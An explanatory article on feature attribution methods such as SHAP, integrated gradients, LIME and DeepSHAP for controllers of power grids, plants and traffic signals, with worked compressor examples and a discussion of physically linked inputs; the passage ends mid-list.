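# Feature attribution for numerical control systems: how it works, how faithful it is and what operators do with it

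## Numerical controllers, their operators and what an attribution is

Feature attribution explains one output of a computer program by scoring how much each input contributed to it. Engineers apply it to the controllers of power grids, industrial plants and traffic signals. These controllers are programs that turn readings such as voltages, temperatures and queue lengths into an action. The reader of the explanation is usually an operator, who supervises the system from a control room and can accept, change or override the controller's output.

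*XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026) gives a small simulated example. The controller receives 37 numbers from a model of a distribution grid, the part of the network that carries power to homes and businesses. Thirty-three are voltages, one for each bus (a point where lines and equipment meet). Two more show whether each of two capacitor banks is on, and the last two give the positions of two tap changers, which raise or lower voltage by adjusting a transformer. The controller picks one of nine actions: switch either bank on or off, move either tap changer up or down a step, or do nothing. Voltages are expressed as fractions of the nominal value, and the American standard ANSI C84.1 allows 0.95 to 1.05.

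Suppose the voltage reading at bus 17 falls to 0.93 and the controller switches on the capacitor bank at bus 24, which raises the voltage nearby. If the operator asks why, a feature attribution gives 37 scores, perhaps with the voltage at bus 17 scoring highest, which may or may not be what the operator wanted to know.

### The control loop and the programs inside it

Numerical controllers work in a loop. At each time step, the controller receives a list of sensor readings called the state. Each number in the state is a feature. The controller computes an action from the state. The action and any other influences change the physical system, and the sensors then take new readings.

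*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory heating network in Darmstadt where one pass through the control loop takes 180 seconds. The state holds tank temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and a record of which machines are running. Each action controls a boiler, a storage tank and two units that burn gas to make both heat and electricity. The boiler and gas units can each be off or run at one of two setpoints (target values that lower-level equipment then tries to hold), and the tank can charge, discharge or idle. That makes 81 combinations, though a minimum running time for the gas units rules some of them out. An action also affects which states the controller meets later, since heat stored this morning is available this evening, but an attribution for one action covers only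 a single pass.

Reinforcement learning produces such a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each action the program receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Training then adjusts the policy, the rule that chooses an action in each state, so that the rewards add up to more over time. In the voltage study the reward for each step is

r = −α · Σ |Vᵢ − 1| − β · (number of buses outside 0.95–1.05) − κ · (1 if a device switched, otherwise 0)

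where Vᵢ is the voltage at bus i and the designers choose the weights α, β and κ. Large deviations cost something, illegal voltages cost a lot, and needless switching costs a little.

Chasing the immediate reward is not enough. Clearing one road junction can jam the next, as Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, point out in their review of traffic signal control. Many methods therefore estimate a value, the total reward that should follow from now on. For action a in state s, assuming the best choices afterwards, it is

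Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In the voltage study γ is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The trained policy is usually a neural network. In the voltage study, it has two hidden layers of 64 units, or roughly 7,000 weights. An engineer reading them will not find a rule about bus 17.

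An optimiser, by contrast, uses a model of the system to search for the actions that do best on stated objectives, and it often recommends setpoints or switching plans without carrying them out. At TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, the plans specify which substations to split in each hour of the next day to route power around an overloaded line. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) rates each plan by the worst line loading if any single element fails, the number of extra splits, the number of times the configuration changes, and the hours away from the normal configuration. Its algorithm returns every plan that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. This took under three minutes for a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, once the power flows for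 each configuration had been computed.

They return a set of plans because operators want to see the trade-offs and choose. This also lets an operator read part of the reason for a plan from its four figures. A policy network outputs only its preferences among actions, although its designers wrote down an equally explicit reward.

A forecasting model turns readings into an estimate, such as tomorrow's demand, and a person or another program decides what to do about it. An attribution for a forecast explains only that estimate, not the decision to start a generator because of it.

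### What operators do and what they ask

Grid operators route power over the lines, schedule maintenance while the grid is running and keep congestion from growing into a blackout. According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues), they work from a day-ahead plan and forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, and mostly test remedies by hand in a simulation tool. Switching a line is quick, but starting a generator can take hours, so operators have to commit to slow remedies before the problem occurs. They remain responsible whatever tool they use.

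Butt and Schäfer (2024), in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, see a role for learned control of frequency and voltage in emergencies that leave no time for a person to act. Explanations are then useful partly afterwards, when engineers investigate the damage.

Process-plant operators watch temperatures, pressures and flows, adjust setpoints, and take over when the automatic control misbehaves. They work on timescales from minutes to days. In the Darmstadt network, the supply should reach 70 °C during production and 55 °C otherwise, a gas unit should run for at least three hours once started, and electricity prices follow a daily cycle. Operators there are used to a controller that follows fixed rules, so they are likely to ask why the new one departs from them. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be slower to accept even a policy that performs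 well if its pattern of behaviour is too unfamiliar. They regard this as a broader problem than explaining individual actions, so a good attribution for every action might still not solve it.

Staff in a traffic centre maintain the timing plans, look out for faults and deal with complaints, but nobody approves each change of the lights. Questions therefore tend to come up after the fact and to concern a pattern, such as why traffic on the side street waits so long at five o'clock. Chen and colleagues see the need for interpretability at this level, where road authorities have to audit a signal plan, adjust it and check that it follows rules such as the minimum green time.

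*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly detailed record of how grid operators question a recommendation. The researchers recorded three senior operators using GridOptions, an optimiser in TenneT's control room, and divided the work into 20 steps, each labelled "why", "what" or "how". Only two are "why" steps: why analyse tomorrow's congestion, and why intervene at all. Seven are "what" steps, such as which hours have an overload and which strategy is best. The other eleven are "how" steps, from opening the right table to seeing which lines are overloaded and which switches to operate.

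None of the 20 steps is about how the optimiser arrived at its proposals. The tool has no screen for that, so the record can't show whether the operators would have looked at one. It does show how much of their ordinary work consists of questions about the grid.

### Which controllers run today

At least one industrial process runs under reinforcement learning. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its learned controllers directly operate acid gas removal, a cleaning step for natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Cook (2025) reports that the plant has since used 10–15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes how Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected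 them to the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions.

The Darmstadt policy also ran on real equipment, though in a research factory. If the temperature in the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range. The policy kept the network stable but performed markedly worse than in simulation. Cases like these are unusual. Outside games, language models and robotics, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds few field applications, and fewer that are adequately documented.

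Learned controllers for power grids are still studied mostly in simulation. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, train theirs on a benchmark that typically simulates a month of operation in five-minute steps, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) still describes real deployment as limited. Optimisers have got further towards deployment. TenneT's operators have daily access to one, GridOptions, but take every decision themselves. However, Britain's system operator, NESO, found that tools of this type had not got beyond test environments or limited control-room support.

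Forecasting models are the ones already in routine use. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* notes that grid operators use them to predict swings in supply and demand. Utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first. But in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said most utilities could not reconstruct what such a system had read, what it had done and why. Nobody can calculate an attribution after the event without a stored copy of the readings.

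Chen and colleagues knew of no deployed reinforcement-learning controller for traffic signals in 2022, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) still lists obstacles to real-world use. The prevailing practice is actuated control, in which vehicle detectors extend or end a green light by fixed rules. The controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) handles real demand profiles, but only at a single simulated junction. So an attribution in the research literature on grids or signals usually explains a controller that has never run a real grid or signal, and the operator it is meant for is often hypothetical.

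### What an attribution answers

An engineer calculates a feature attribution from the controller, the current state and a baseline, which is a state (or set of states) used for comparison. The result is a score for how much each feature contributed to one output, such as how much the reading at bus 17 raised the controller's preference for switching on the bank. Most studies in this field use SHAP, a family of methods that estimate the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory.

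An operator who asks "why" could mean at least three things: what the controller computed, what is happening in the plant, or what to do. An attribution explains only the first, as a broken sensor shows. If the true voltage at bus 17 is a normal 0.99 but the sensor reads 0.93, the controller receives the same 37 numbers as it would in a real sag, so its computation and the attribution scores are the same. The scores are correct in both cases because the controller did act on the 0.93 reading. Conversely, retraining the controller may change the scores even when nothing physical has changed.

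Attribution also cannot score a cause that nobody measures, however much it matters to the plant. Each storage tank at Darmstadt has three temperature sensors, too few to show accurately how much heat the tank holds, so whatever the sensors miss gets no score.

Working out what to do from an attribution is even harder. An attribution can be just as accurate for a badly trained controller as for a good one. If the controller switches on the wrong bank because of bus 17, a high score for bus 17 is correct. The scores also don't show how the other eight actions would have affected the voltages, or that a repair crew was working on the line that afternoon.

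Chowdhury and Li (2026) observe in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* that power-system researchers often treat high-scoring features as critical components of the system because disturbing those features changes the model's output a lot. But this is evidence only about the model. For example, a line can be vital to the grid even if the controller doesn't use its reading.

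Jadhav and colleagues found the same gap when they used a language model to turn scores into sentences for operators. Given only the scores, the language model could list the important features but could not explain why a particular voltage mattered. To get that explanation, they had to add the layout of the network and the physical effect of each device to the language model's instructions.

The scores can still help with the other two questions if the operator brings some knowledge to them. For example, an operator who knows that the sensor at bus 17 has been drifting, and sees that its reading drove the action, has a good reason to override the action.

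### Readings are not pixels

Many familiar examples of feature attribution come from image classifiers, where the method highlights the pixels that influenced the output. A viewer can quickly see whether the highlighted pixels are on the dog or on the grass behind it, although this check can mislead. With a list of 37 scores, the reader can't make even this check. Unless they have the network diagram in mind, they can't tell whether bus 17 should plausibly rank above or below bus 30.

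A numerical controller's inputs have names, units and limits, so a single value means more than a single pixel does. A voltage of 0.93 is below the permitted minimum, and water returning to the Darmstadt gas units at more than 65 °C is too hot for them. An engineer can therefore compare the attribution scores with known physics. Low voltage should push the controller towards switching a capacitor bank on, and a reading close to the bank should normally count for more than one at the far end of the grid. If the scores disagree with the physics, either the controller has learned something strange or the attribution misdescribes it, and engineering knowledge alone can't show which is true.

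The voltages in the example usually move by a few hundredths, while the capacitor features are either 0 or 1. A change of one unit is routine switching for a capacitor bank but would be catastrophic for a voltage, so any method that measures the response to a unit change has to rescale the features before their scores are comparable.

Readings also can't vary one at a time. An image with one grey patch is still an image, but the voltages in a connected grid move together. Jadhav and colleagues note that overwriting one voltage while leaving the other 32 alone produces a physically impossible state.

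## How importance scores are calculated for a control action

An engineer who wants scores for a control action has to choose which output to explain, which baseline to compare it with and which method to use. Each choice can change the scores, as an invented compressor controller shows. It sets the compressor's output, as a percentage of capacity, from two features:

f(a, b) = 40a + 30b + 20ab

The pressure shortfall a and the forecast demand b both range from 0 to 1, and the last term adds extra output when both are high. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 90 in the current state (1, 1), so there are 90 points to divide between the two inputs.

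Suppose the engineer switches the features from their baseline values to their current values one at a time. If a goes first, it adds 40 and b then adds 50. If b goes first, it adds 30 and a then adds 60. Averaging over the two orders gives 50 for a and 40 for b. These are the Shapley values, and they add up to 90.

### Which output to explain

For the compressor the natural choice is the setpoint, and the scores then come in the same units as the setpoint. A controller that picks one of nine actions is harder. The chosen action itself makes a poor target because it stays the same until some threshold and then jumps. A policy network for such a controller usually computes a number for each action, called a logit, and then turns the logits z into probabilities:

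pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Probabilities are easier to read than logits, but they flatten out near 0 and 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example in which two inputs add up to a logit and the probability starts at 0.5. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the probability rises to almost 1 and the first input is credited with the whole increase of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability also rises to almost 1, but each input is credited with 0.25. The first input now adds twice as much to the logit, yet its score has halved. They therefore prefer to explain the logit. They also subtract a feature's average contribution across all the actions from its contribution to each one, since raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability.

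Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* that scores for the chosen action don't explain why the controller chose it over the others. One remedy is to calculate scores for the difference between two actions' logits. Suppose the voltage at bus 17 adds 2.0 to the logit for switching on the capacitor bank at bus 24 and 1.9 to the logit for switching on the other bank. The voltage then had a lot to do with the controller switching on a bank, but it contributed only 0.1 to the difference between the two logits, which determines which bank the controller prefers.

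Many controllers set several actuators at once. ASSUME's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial* covers a simulated power plant that reads 38 numbers and sets two prices in an electricity market, one for the minimum output it must run at and one for the flexible remainder. The tutorial calculates importance scores for each price separately. After a short training run, the price forecast for seven hours ahead mattered most to both, but a higher forecast raised the first price and lowered the second. The Shapley value for a sum of outputs equals the sum of the separate Shapley values, so these two effects would have partly cancelled if the scores had been calculated for the sum of the prices. Scoring the sum makes more sense when the actuators share a unit and their total matters, such as the total load that a grid controller disconnects.

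In reinforcement learning, the engineer can also explain the network's estimate of future reward. Explaining the reward the policy actually earns requires a different calculation, because an action's effects unfold over many steps.

### Which baseline to compare with

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. A power grid has no obvious equivalent, since setting all 33 voltages to zero describes a blackout, which is not a neutral state. Shrikumar and colleagues more usefully suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

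An operator who wants to know why the voltage controller is acting at all can use a baseline with every bus at 1.00, while one who wants to know what has changed can use the state five minutes ago. In the compressor example, suppose the pressure shortfall has lasted all morning and the engineer uses (1, 0) as the baseline. The output at that baseline is already 40, so the Shapley values divide only the remaining 50 points, with 0 for the shortfall and 50 for demand.

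Pressure gets a score of zero even though the output would be only 30 without the shortfall, so an operator could easily wrongly conclude that the controller ignores pressure. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a Shapley value of zero, so a baseline taken from the recent past will hide any problem that has persisted. An operator therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret the scores.

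Engineers often use a set of past states as the baseline instead of a single state. The ASSUME tutorial uses 85% of the states stored during training. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to fill in the missing features from randomly drawn states and average the controller's output. Averaging the states first and using the result as a single baseline takes less computation, but the averaged state can contain impossible values, such as a capacitor bank that is half on.

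The shortcut can also change the scores. Suppose the compressor's output has a cap of 60 and the two baseline states are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Averaging the outputs gives Shapley values of 17.5 for the shortfall and 22.5 for demand. Using the averaged state (0.5, 0) as the baseline instead gives 10 and 30. Both pairs add up to 40, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

All these calculations run the controller on inputs that mix current and baseline values. When the inputs are physically linked, many of these combinations could never occur.

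### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is the cheapest score. For feature i it is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. For the compressor:

∂f/∂a = 40 + 20b and ∂f/∂b = 30 + 20a

In the current state, the partial derivatives are 60 and 50. Multiplying each by its feature's distance from the baseline, which is 1, gives scores that add up to 110 instead of 90, because both scores include the 20 points from the joint term. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change from the current state, but it doesn't divide the output among the features.

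The problem gets worse when the actuator reaches its limit. With a cap of 60, the controller still commands 90, but the compressor delivers 60. A small change in either feature doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. The output stays at 60 unless the shortfall alone falls below 0.5 or forecast demand alone falls below 0.4. An operator who sees two zeros might conclude that neither feature mattered, although together they drove the compressor from idle to its limit.

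Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the current state x. The integrated gradient for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Along this line a and b both equal t, and the request is 70t + 20t². It reaches the cap of 60 at t ≈ 0.712, and the gradients are zero after that. Integrating up to that point gives scores of about 33.6 for the shortfall and 26.4 for demand. Without the cap, the scores are 50 and 40, the same as the Shapley values.

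Computed exactly, integrated gradients add up to the difference between the current output and the baseline output. In practice, engineers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and they can check the approximation by comparing its total with that difference. For the capped compressor, five equal steps give a total of 51.6 instead of 60, while twenty give 59.5. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral within 5%.

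They also argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their type that treated interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved uniqueness under four different sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). These results do not show that the straight line used by integrated gradients is the right path through the states of a physical plant.

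Both methods need derivatives. In a neural network, a backward pass computes them by working from the output back to the inputs. A controller made of if-then rules has zero gradient almost everywhere, and differentiating through an optimiser requires extra mathematics.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only the controller's outputs. LIME creates many altered versions of the current state and runs the controller on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the current state, and uses the model's coefficients as the importance scores.

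In the form that matters here, each altered version z keeps some features at their current values and replaces the rest with baseline values. LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) for a version at distance D from the current state, and Ω penalises models that use too many features. The engineer chooses the width σ.

With two features, there are only four versions of the state. Suppose σ gives the current state a weight of 1, each state with one feature replaced a weight of 1/2, and the baseline a weight of 1/4. For the uncapped compressor, the coefficients are then 53.3 and 43.3, which add up to 96.7. With equal weights, they would be 50 and 40. So the scores depend partly on the width σ, which has no physical meaning. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) criticise LIME for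 choosing these weights by rule of thumb.

A linear model can also fit badly close to the current state. For the capped compressor, the same weights give a linear model that predicts an output of 61.1, above the cap. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered versions and showing the result to the user.

### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

With n features there are n! orders in which to switch them on. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all of them. Since a feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it, an engineer can write the average as a sum over subsets S:

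φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their current values and the rest have baseline values.

The formula is appealing because it is the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, features with identical effects get identical scores, and the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores. But it is unique only once v is fixed, and the conditions don't determine which output or baseline an engineer should use.

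They also don't settle whether to prefer Shapley values to integrated gradients. Consider a controller whose output is the smaller of two permitted flows, currently 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the flow of 1, which limits the output. Shapley values give each flow 0.5, because the output would be zero if either were missing. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients would probably be more useful to an operator deciding which limit to raise.

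The exact sum needs an output for every subset of the n features, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the controller. The voltage controller has 37 features, so it would need about 137 billion runs. At a million runs a second, that would take about 38 hours.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, replaces the sum with a regression on a sample of subsets:

1. Draw subsets at random, each with probability proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size.
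2. For each one, keep the current values of the features in the subset, fill in the rest from the baseline and run the controller.
3. Fit a linear model to the outputs, and force its coefficients to add up to the difference between the current output and the baseline output.

The weights are largest for subsets that contain very few features or nearly all of them. With these weights, the regression on all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values, so KernelSHAP is in effect LIME with the weights and the penalty fixed by theory. For the compressor, only the two subsets with one feature are left to fit. Their outputs are 40 and 30, which together fall 20 points short of the 90 that the coefficients must add up to. The best fit adds half of the missing points to each feature, which gives 50 and 40 again. With the cap, the total is 60 and the best fit subtracts 5 points from each, which gives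 35 and 25.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the internal structure of a neural network. It builds on DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced. The engineer runs the network on both the baseline and the current state and compares the value of every unit in the two runs. For each connection, the method calculates a multiplier, which is a unit's contribution to the next unit divided by its own change from the baseline. Multipliers combine along a path much as derivatives do:

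m(x → z) = Σ m(x → yⱼ) · m(yⱼ → z)

where the sum runs over the units yⱼ between x and z. The final score is the input's multiplier times its distance from the baseline. One backward pass gives the scores for all the inputs.

The capped compressor works as a network of two parts. The first calculates the request, with contributions of 50 and 40. The second applies the cap, which reduces the request of 90 to an output of 60, so the multiplier is 60/90, or 2/3. DeepSHAP multiplies each contribution by this and gives 33.3 and 26.7. If the engineer treated the whole capped formula as a single part and calculated its Shapley values directly, the result would be the exact values, 35 and 25.

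So the scores depend on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because two networks with the same output for every input can get different scores. This matters for controllers because engineers often rewrite or compress a network before installing it. The gap in the compressor example is small, but such errors can arise in many more places in a network with many layers.

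The table gives the scores for the shortfall and for demand, in that order, with the baseline at (0, 0).

| Method | What it needs | Cost for one output and one baseline | No cap (output 90) | Cap at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × distance | Derivatives | One backward pass | 60, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives | Usually 20–300 backward passes | 50, 40 | 33.6, 26.4 |
| LIME, with the weights above | Outputs only | Often thousands of runs | 53.3, 43.3 | 33.3, 23.3 |
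| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only | 2ⁿ runs | 50, 40 | 35, 25 |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | One run per sampled subset | 50, 40 | 35, 25 |
| DeepSHAP | The network's internal values | One backward pass | 50, 40 | 33.3, 26.7 |

At the cap, all the methods except the gradient give results within a few points of each other. For a saturated actuator, it matters more whether the engineer explains the request or the delivered output. The request of 90, with Shapley values of 50 and 40, shows how far the controller is trying to exceed the limit, while the delivered 60 is what the plant received. An engineer who stores only the delivered value can't explain the request later. An operator who wants to know what would bring the compressor off its limit would probably find the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 most useful, but none of the methods in the table reports them.

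### One decision or an average over many

All these scores are local, meaning that they explain one output in one state. Engineers also want a global picture of what the controller generally relies on, and the usual way to get one is to average the size of each feature's score over many states:

Iᵢ = (1/N) · Σ |φᵢ(xₖ)|

Averaging the absolute values of the scores stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also removes the direction of the effect, so the average can't show whether a high reading raises or lowers the output. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the other way round.

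For a safety-critical plant, the more serious problem is that the average weights each state by how often it occurs. Suppose the compressor controller also reads a trip signal c, which is normally 0 and forces the output to zero when it is 1. If the signal comes on in the state (1, 1), the Shapley values are 23.3 for the shortfall, 18.3 for demand and −41.7 for the trip signal, which has the largest score in absolute value. But if the signal is on in only one state out of 1,000 and scores zero in the rest, its mean absolute score is about 0.04. A shortfall that typically scores 20 would have an average about 500 times larger.

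An engineer who used that ranking to decide which sensors to maintain, or which inputs to drop from a smaller model, could neglect or remove the one that shuts the compressor down. The risk is greater when the scores are averaged over stored operating data, which may contain no emergencies. Engineers can reduce it by calculating separate averages for normal and emergency states, or by reporting each feature's largest score next to its mean. The ASSUME tutorial plots every state's score as well as a bar chart of the averages, and an isolated extreme point would be visible in the plot of individual scores.

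Ribeiro and colleagues propose picking a small set of representative states and showing the explanation for each. Another global method, SAGE, scores each feature by how much it improves a model's predictions on average over a whole dataset, so rare events still have little effect on the scores.

### Sampling error and computing time

KernelSHAP draws its subsets at random, so two runs on the same state can give different scores. If the two voltages with the highest Shapley values are close, an operator who asks for the explanation twice might see a different one ranked first each time.

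Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured this error over 250 repeated runs on one prediction. Almost all of it was random scatter rather than consistent bias. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They propose sampling until the largest standard deviation is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They also suggest running the controller a second time for each sampled subset, with the kept and replaced features swapped. On four datasets, this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, or about 9 on average.

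A later estimator by Musco and Witter samples every subset size with equal probability and has about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software. They proved that the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to n log n. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) compares the two methods under its own accuracy criterion and finds n log⁴ n samples sufficient for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Musco and Witter's version. These bounds leave out constant factors, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how many samples 37 voltages and switch positions require.

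Comparisons also depend on what counts as a sample. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares KernelSHAP with a method that samples complete orderings of the features. For the same number of samples, the second method had much less scatter. But with ten features, each of its samples took 20 model runs, compared with two for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP was therefore more efficient where running the model takes up most of the computing time.

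Running the model usually takes up the most computing time, according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). This is rarely a problem for a small policy network, which a computer can run thousands of times in well under a second. But a large set of baseline states multiplies the work. With 1,000 subsets and 1,000 baseline states, one explanation takes a million runs. Optimisers are much slower. TenneT's planning algorithm took up to three minutes for a congested day, so even 1,000 runs could take 50 hours and finish after that day was over.

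### Networks that output Shapley values

A controller that acts every few seconds may need a new explanation for each action. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which does most of the computation in advance by training a second neural network to output the scores. The method has three steps when the scores explain the probability π(s, a) of action a in state s.

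They first train a network to predict this probability when some of the features are hidden. Many states share the same visible readings, so the network's best prediction is the average probability across those states, and this average serves as v(S). The missing values therefore come from states the policy visits rather than from a fixed baseline.

They then train a second network, whose output φ̂ᵢ is the estimated score for feature i, to minimise the average over states, actions and subsets of

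[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ ]²

where the sum runs over the features in S and v(∅) is the prediction with everything hidden. The subsets follow the KernelSHAP weights. Finally, the method spreads any remaining difference equally over the features so that the scores add up to π(s, a) − v(∅). Once both networks are trained, a new state needs no repeated sampling.

Beechey and Şimşek first tested the method on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, which is small enough to calculate the exact Shapley values. In the main test, which explained the policy's expected reward, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. A typical error could therefore be as large as 0.1, which might be too much to rank features with similar scores. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second.

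In a grid-world game, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. The next tests used Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 710,000 to 780,000, with no clear increase as the games grew. Nobody can calculate the exact scores for games this large, so these figures show only that training stabilized. A low training error for the second network means that it matches the first network's estimates, which could be wrong.

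Beechey and Şimşek removed the first network by replacing its prediction with the action's probability in one randomly drawn state with the same visible readings. In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v(S).

They also tested the explanation networks while the policy was still learning. When the networks were updated once or twice for each policy update, the error jumped whenever the policy improved quickly, but with ten or fifty updates it stayed fairly low. An engineer who retrains a controller therefore has to retrain its explanation networks too, or the scores will describe the old policy.

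The largest game has 36 features, about as many as the voltage controller's 37, but its states are discrete. Voltages are continuous, so a controller will almost never receive exactly the same readings twice, and Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that this makes it much harder to estimate how often each state occurs. They also did not record computing times, so it is unclear how many explanations an engineer would need before the training saved time overall.

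## Inputs that physics ties together

These methods mix current and baseline readings, so the scores for a plant or grid depend partly on how the controller behaves in states that could never occur.

### Why readings move together

In a power grid, the power-flow equations relate the voltages to the power that each bus supplies or consumes. Along one section of a distribution line, the drop in voltage is roughly

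Vᵢ − Vⱼ ≈ rP + xQ

where P and Q are the active and reactive power flowing through the section, and r and x are its resistance and reactance. (Reactive power does no useful work but strongly affects voltage.) Suppose buses 16, 17 and 18 follow one another along a line of equal sections and read 0.935, 0.930 and 0.925. Replacing the reading at bus 17 with 1.00 turns the drop of 0.005 before it into a rise of 0.065, and the drop after it grows to 0.075. To produce those voltages, a generator at bus 17 would have to send out about 28 times the power that normally flows past it.

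In a process plant, the equivalent constraint is the mass balance. The level in a tank changes at a rate set by the inflow minus the outflow. If the level is steady and 50 litres a second are leaving, then 50 must be arriving, so a baseline inflow of 30 is inconsistent with the other two readings. Temperatures are similarly constrained because hot water rises. The top sensor in a heat storage tank should normally be the warmest, but mixing readings from two different hours can make the bottom appear warmer than the top.

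Duplicate sensors are the simplest case. Plants often measure an important quantity twice, and the two readings should be equal apart from noise.

The controller's past actions also tie inputs together. For example, a voltage controller may have switched on a capacitor bank earlier, and the bank raised the voltages. If the attribution method changes the bank's input to off but keeps the raised voltages, nothing in the state explains them.

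Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe the general case in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If d independent quantities determine n readings, the readings satisfy n − d equations, apart from noise. The possible states then form a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside the n-dimensional space of all combinations of readings. Replacing readings one at a time usually produces a combination that is not on that surface.

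### What a network computes in an impossible state

Training adjusts a policy network only on the states that the simulator or plant produces, so almost anything can happen elsewhere. Suppose two sensors measure the voltage at one bus and always agree. A controller reads only the first and orders reactive power to raise the voltage:

f(V₁, V₂) = 1000(1 − V₁)

When both sensors read 0.93, the output is 70. Now compare a second controller:

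g(V₁, V₂) = 1000(1 − V₁) + 5000(V₁ − V₂)

The extra term is zero whenever the sensors agree, so both controllers give the same output in every state that occurs, and they can't be distinguished using any amount of training data. But in the mixed state with V₁ = 0.93 and V₂ = 1.00, the first controller still gives 70, while the second gives −280, a command to lower the voltage.

Accuracy on real states is therefore weak evidence that a network responds correctly to an isolated change. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow. They trained a network to forecast the three variables a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data. They also used the equations to calculate the sensitivities and attributions the network would have if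 it had learned the physics. The network's values sometimes differed most from these reference values where its forecasts were best.

### Three ways to fill in a missing reading

The Shapley formula needs a value v(S) for the output when only the readings in a set S are known. Let x be the current state, X a state drawn at random from past operation, and R the readings outside S. There are three common definitions:

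- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
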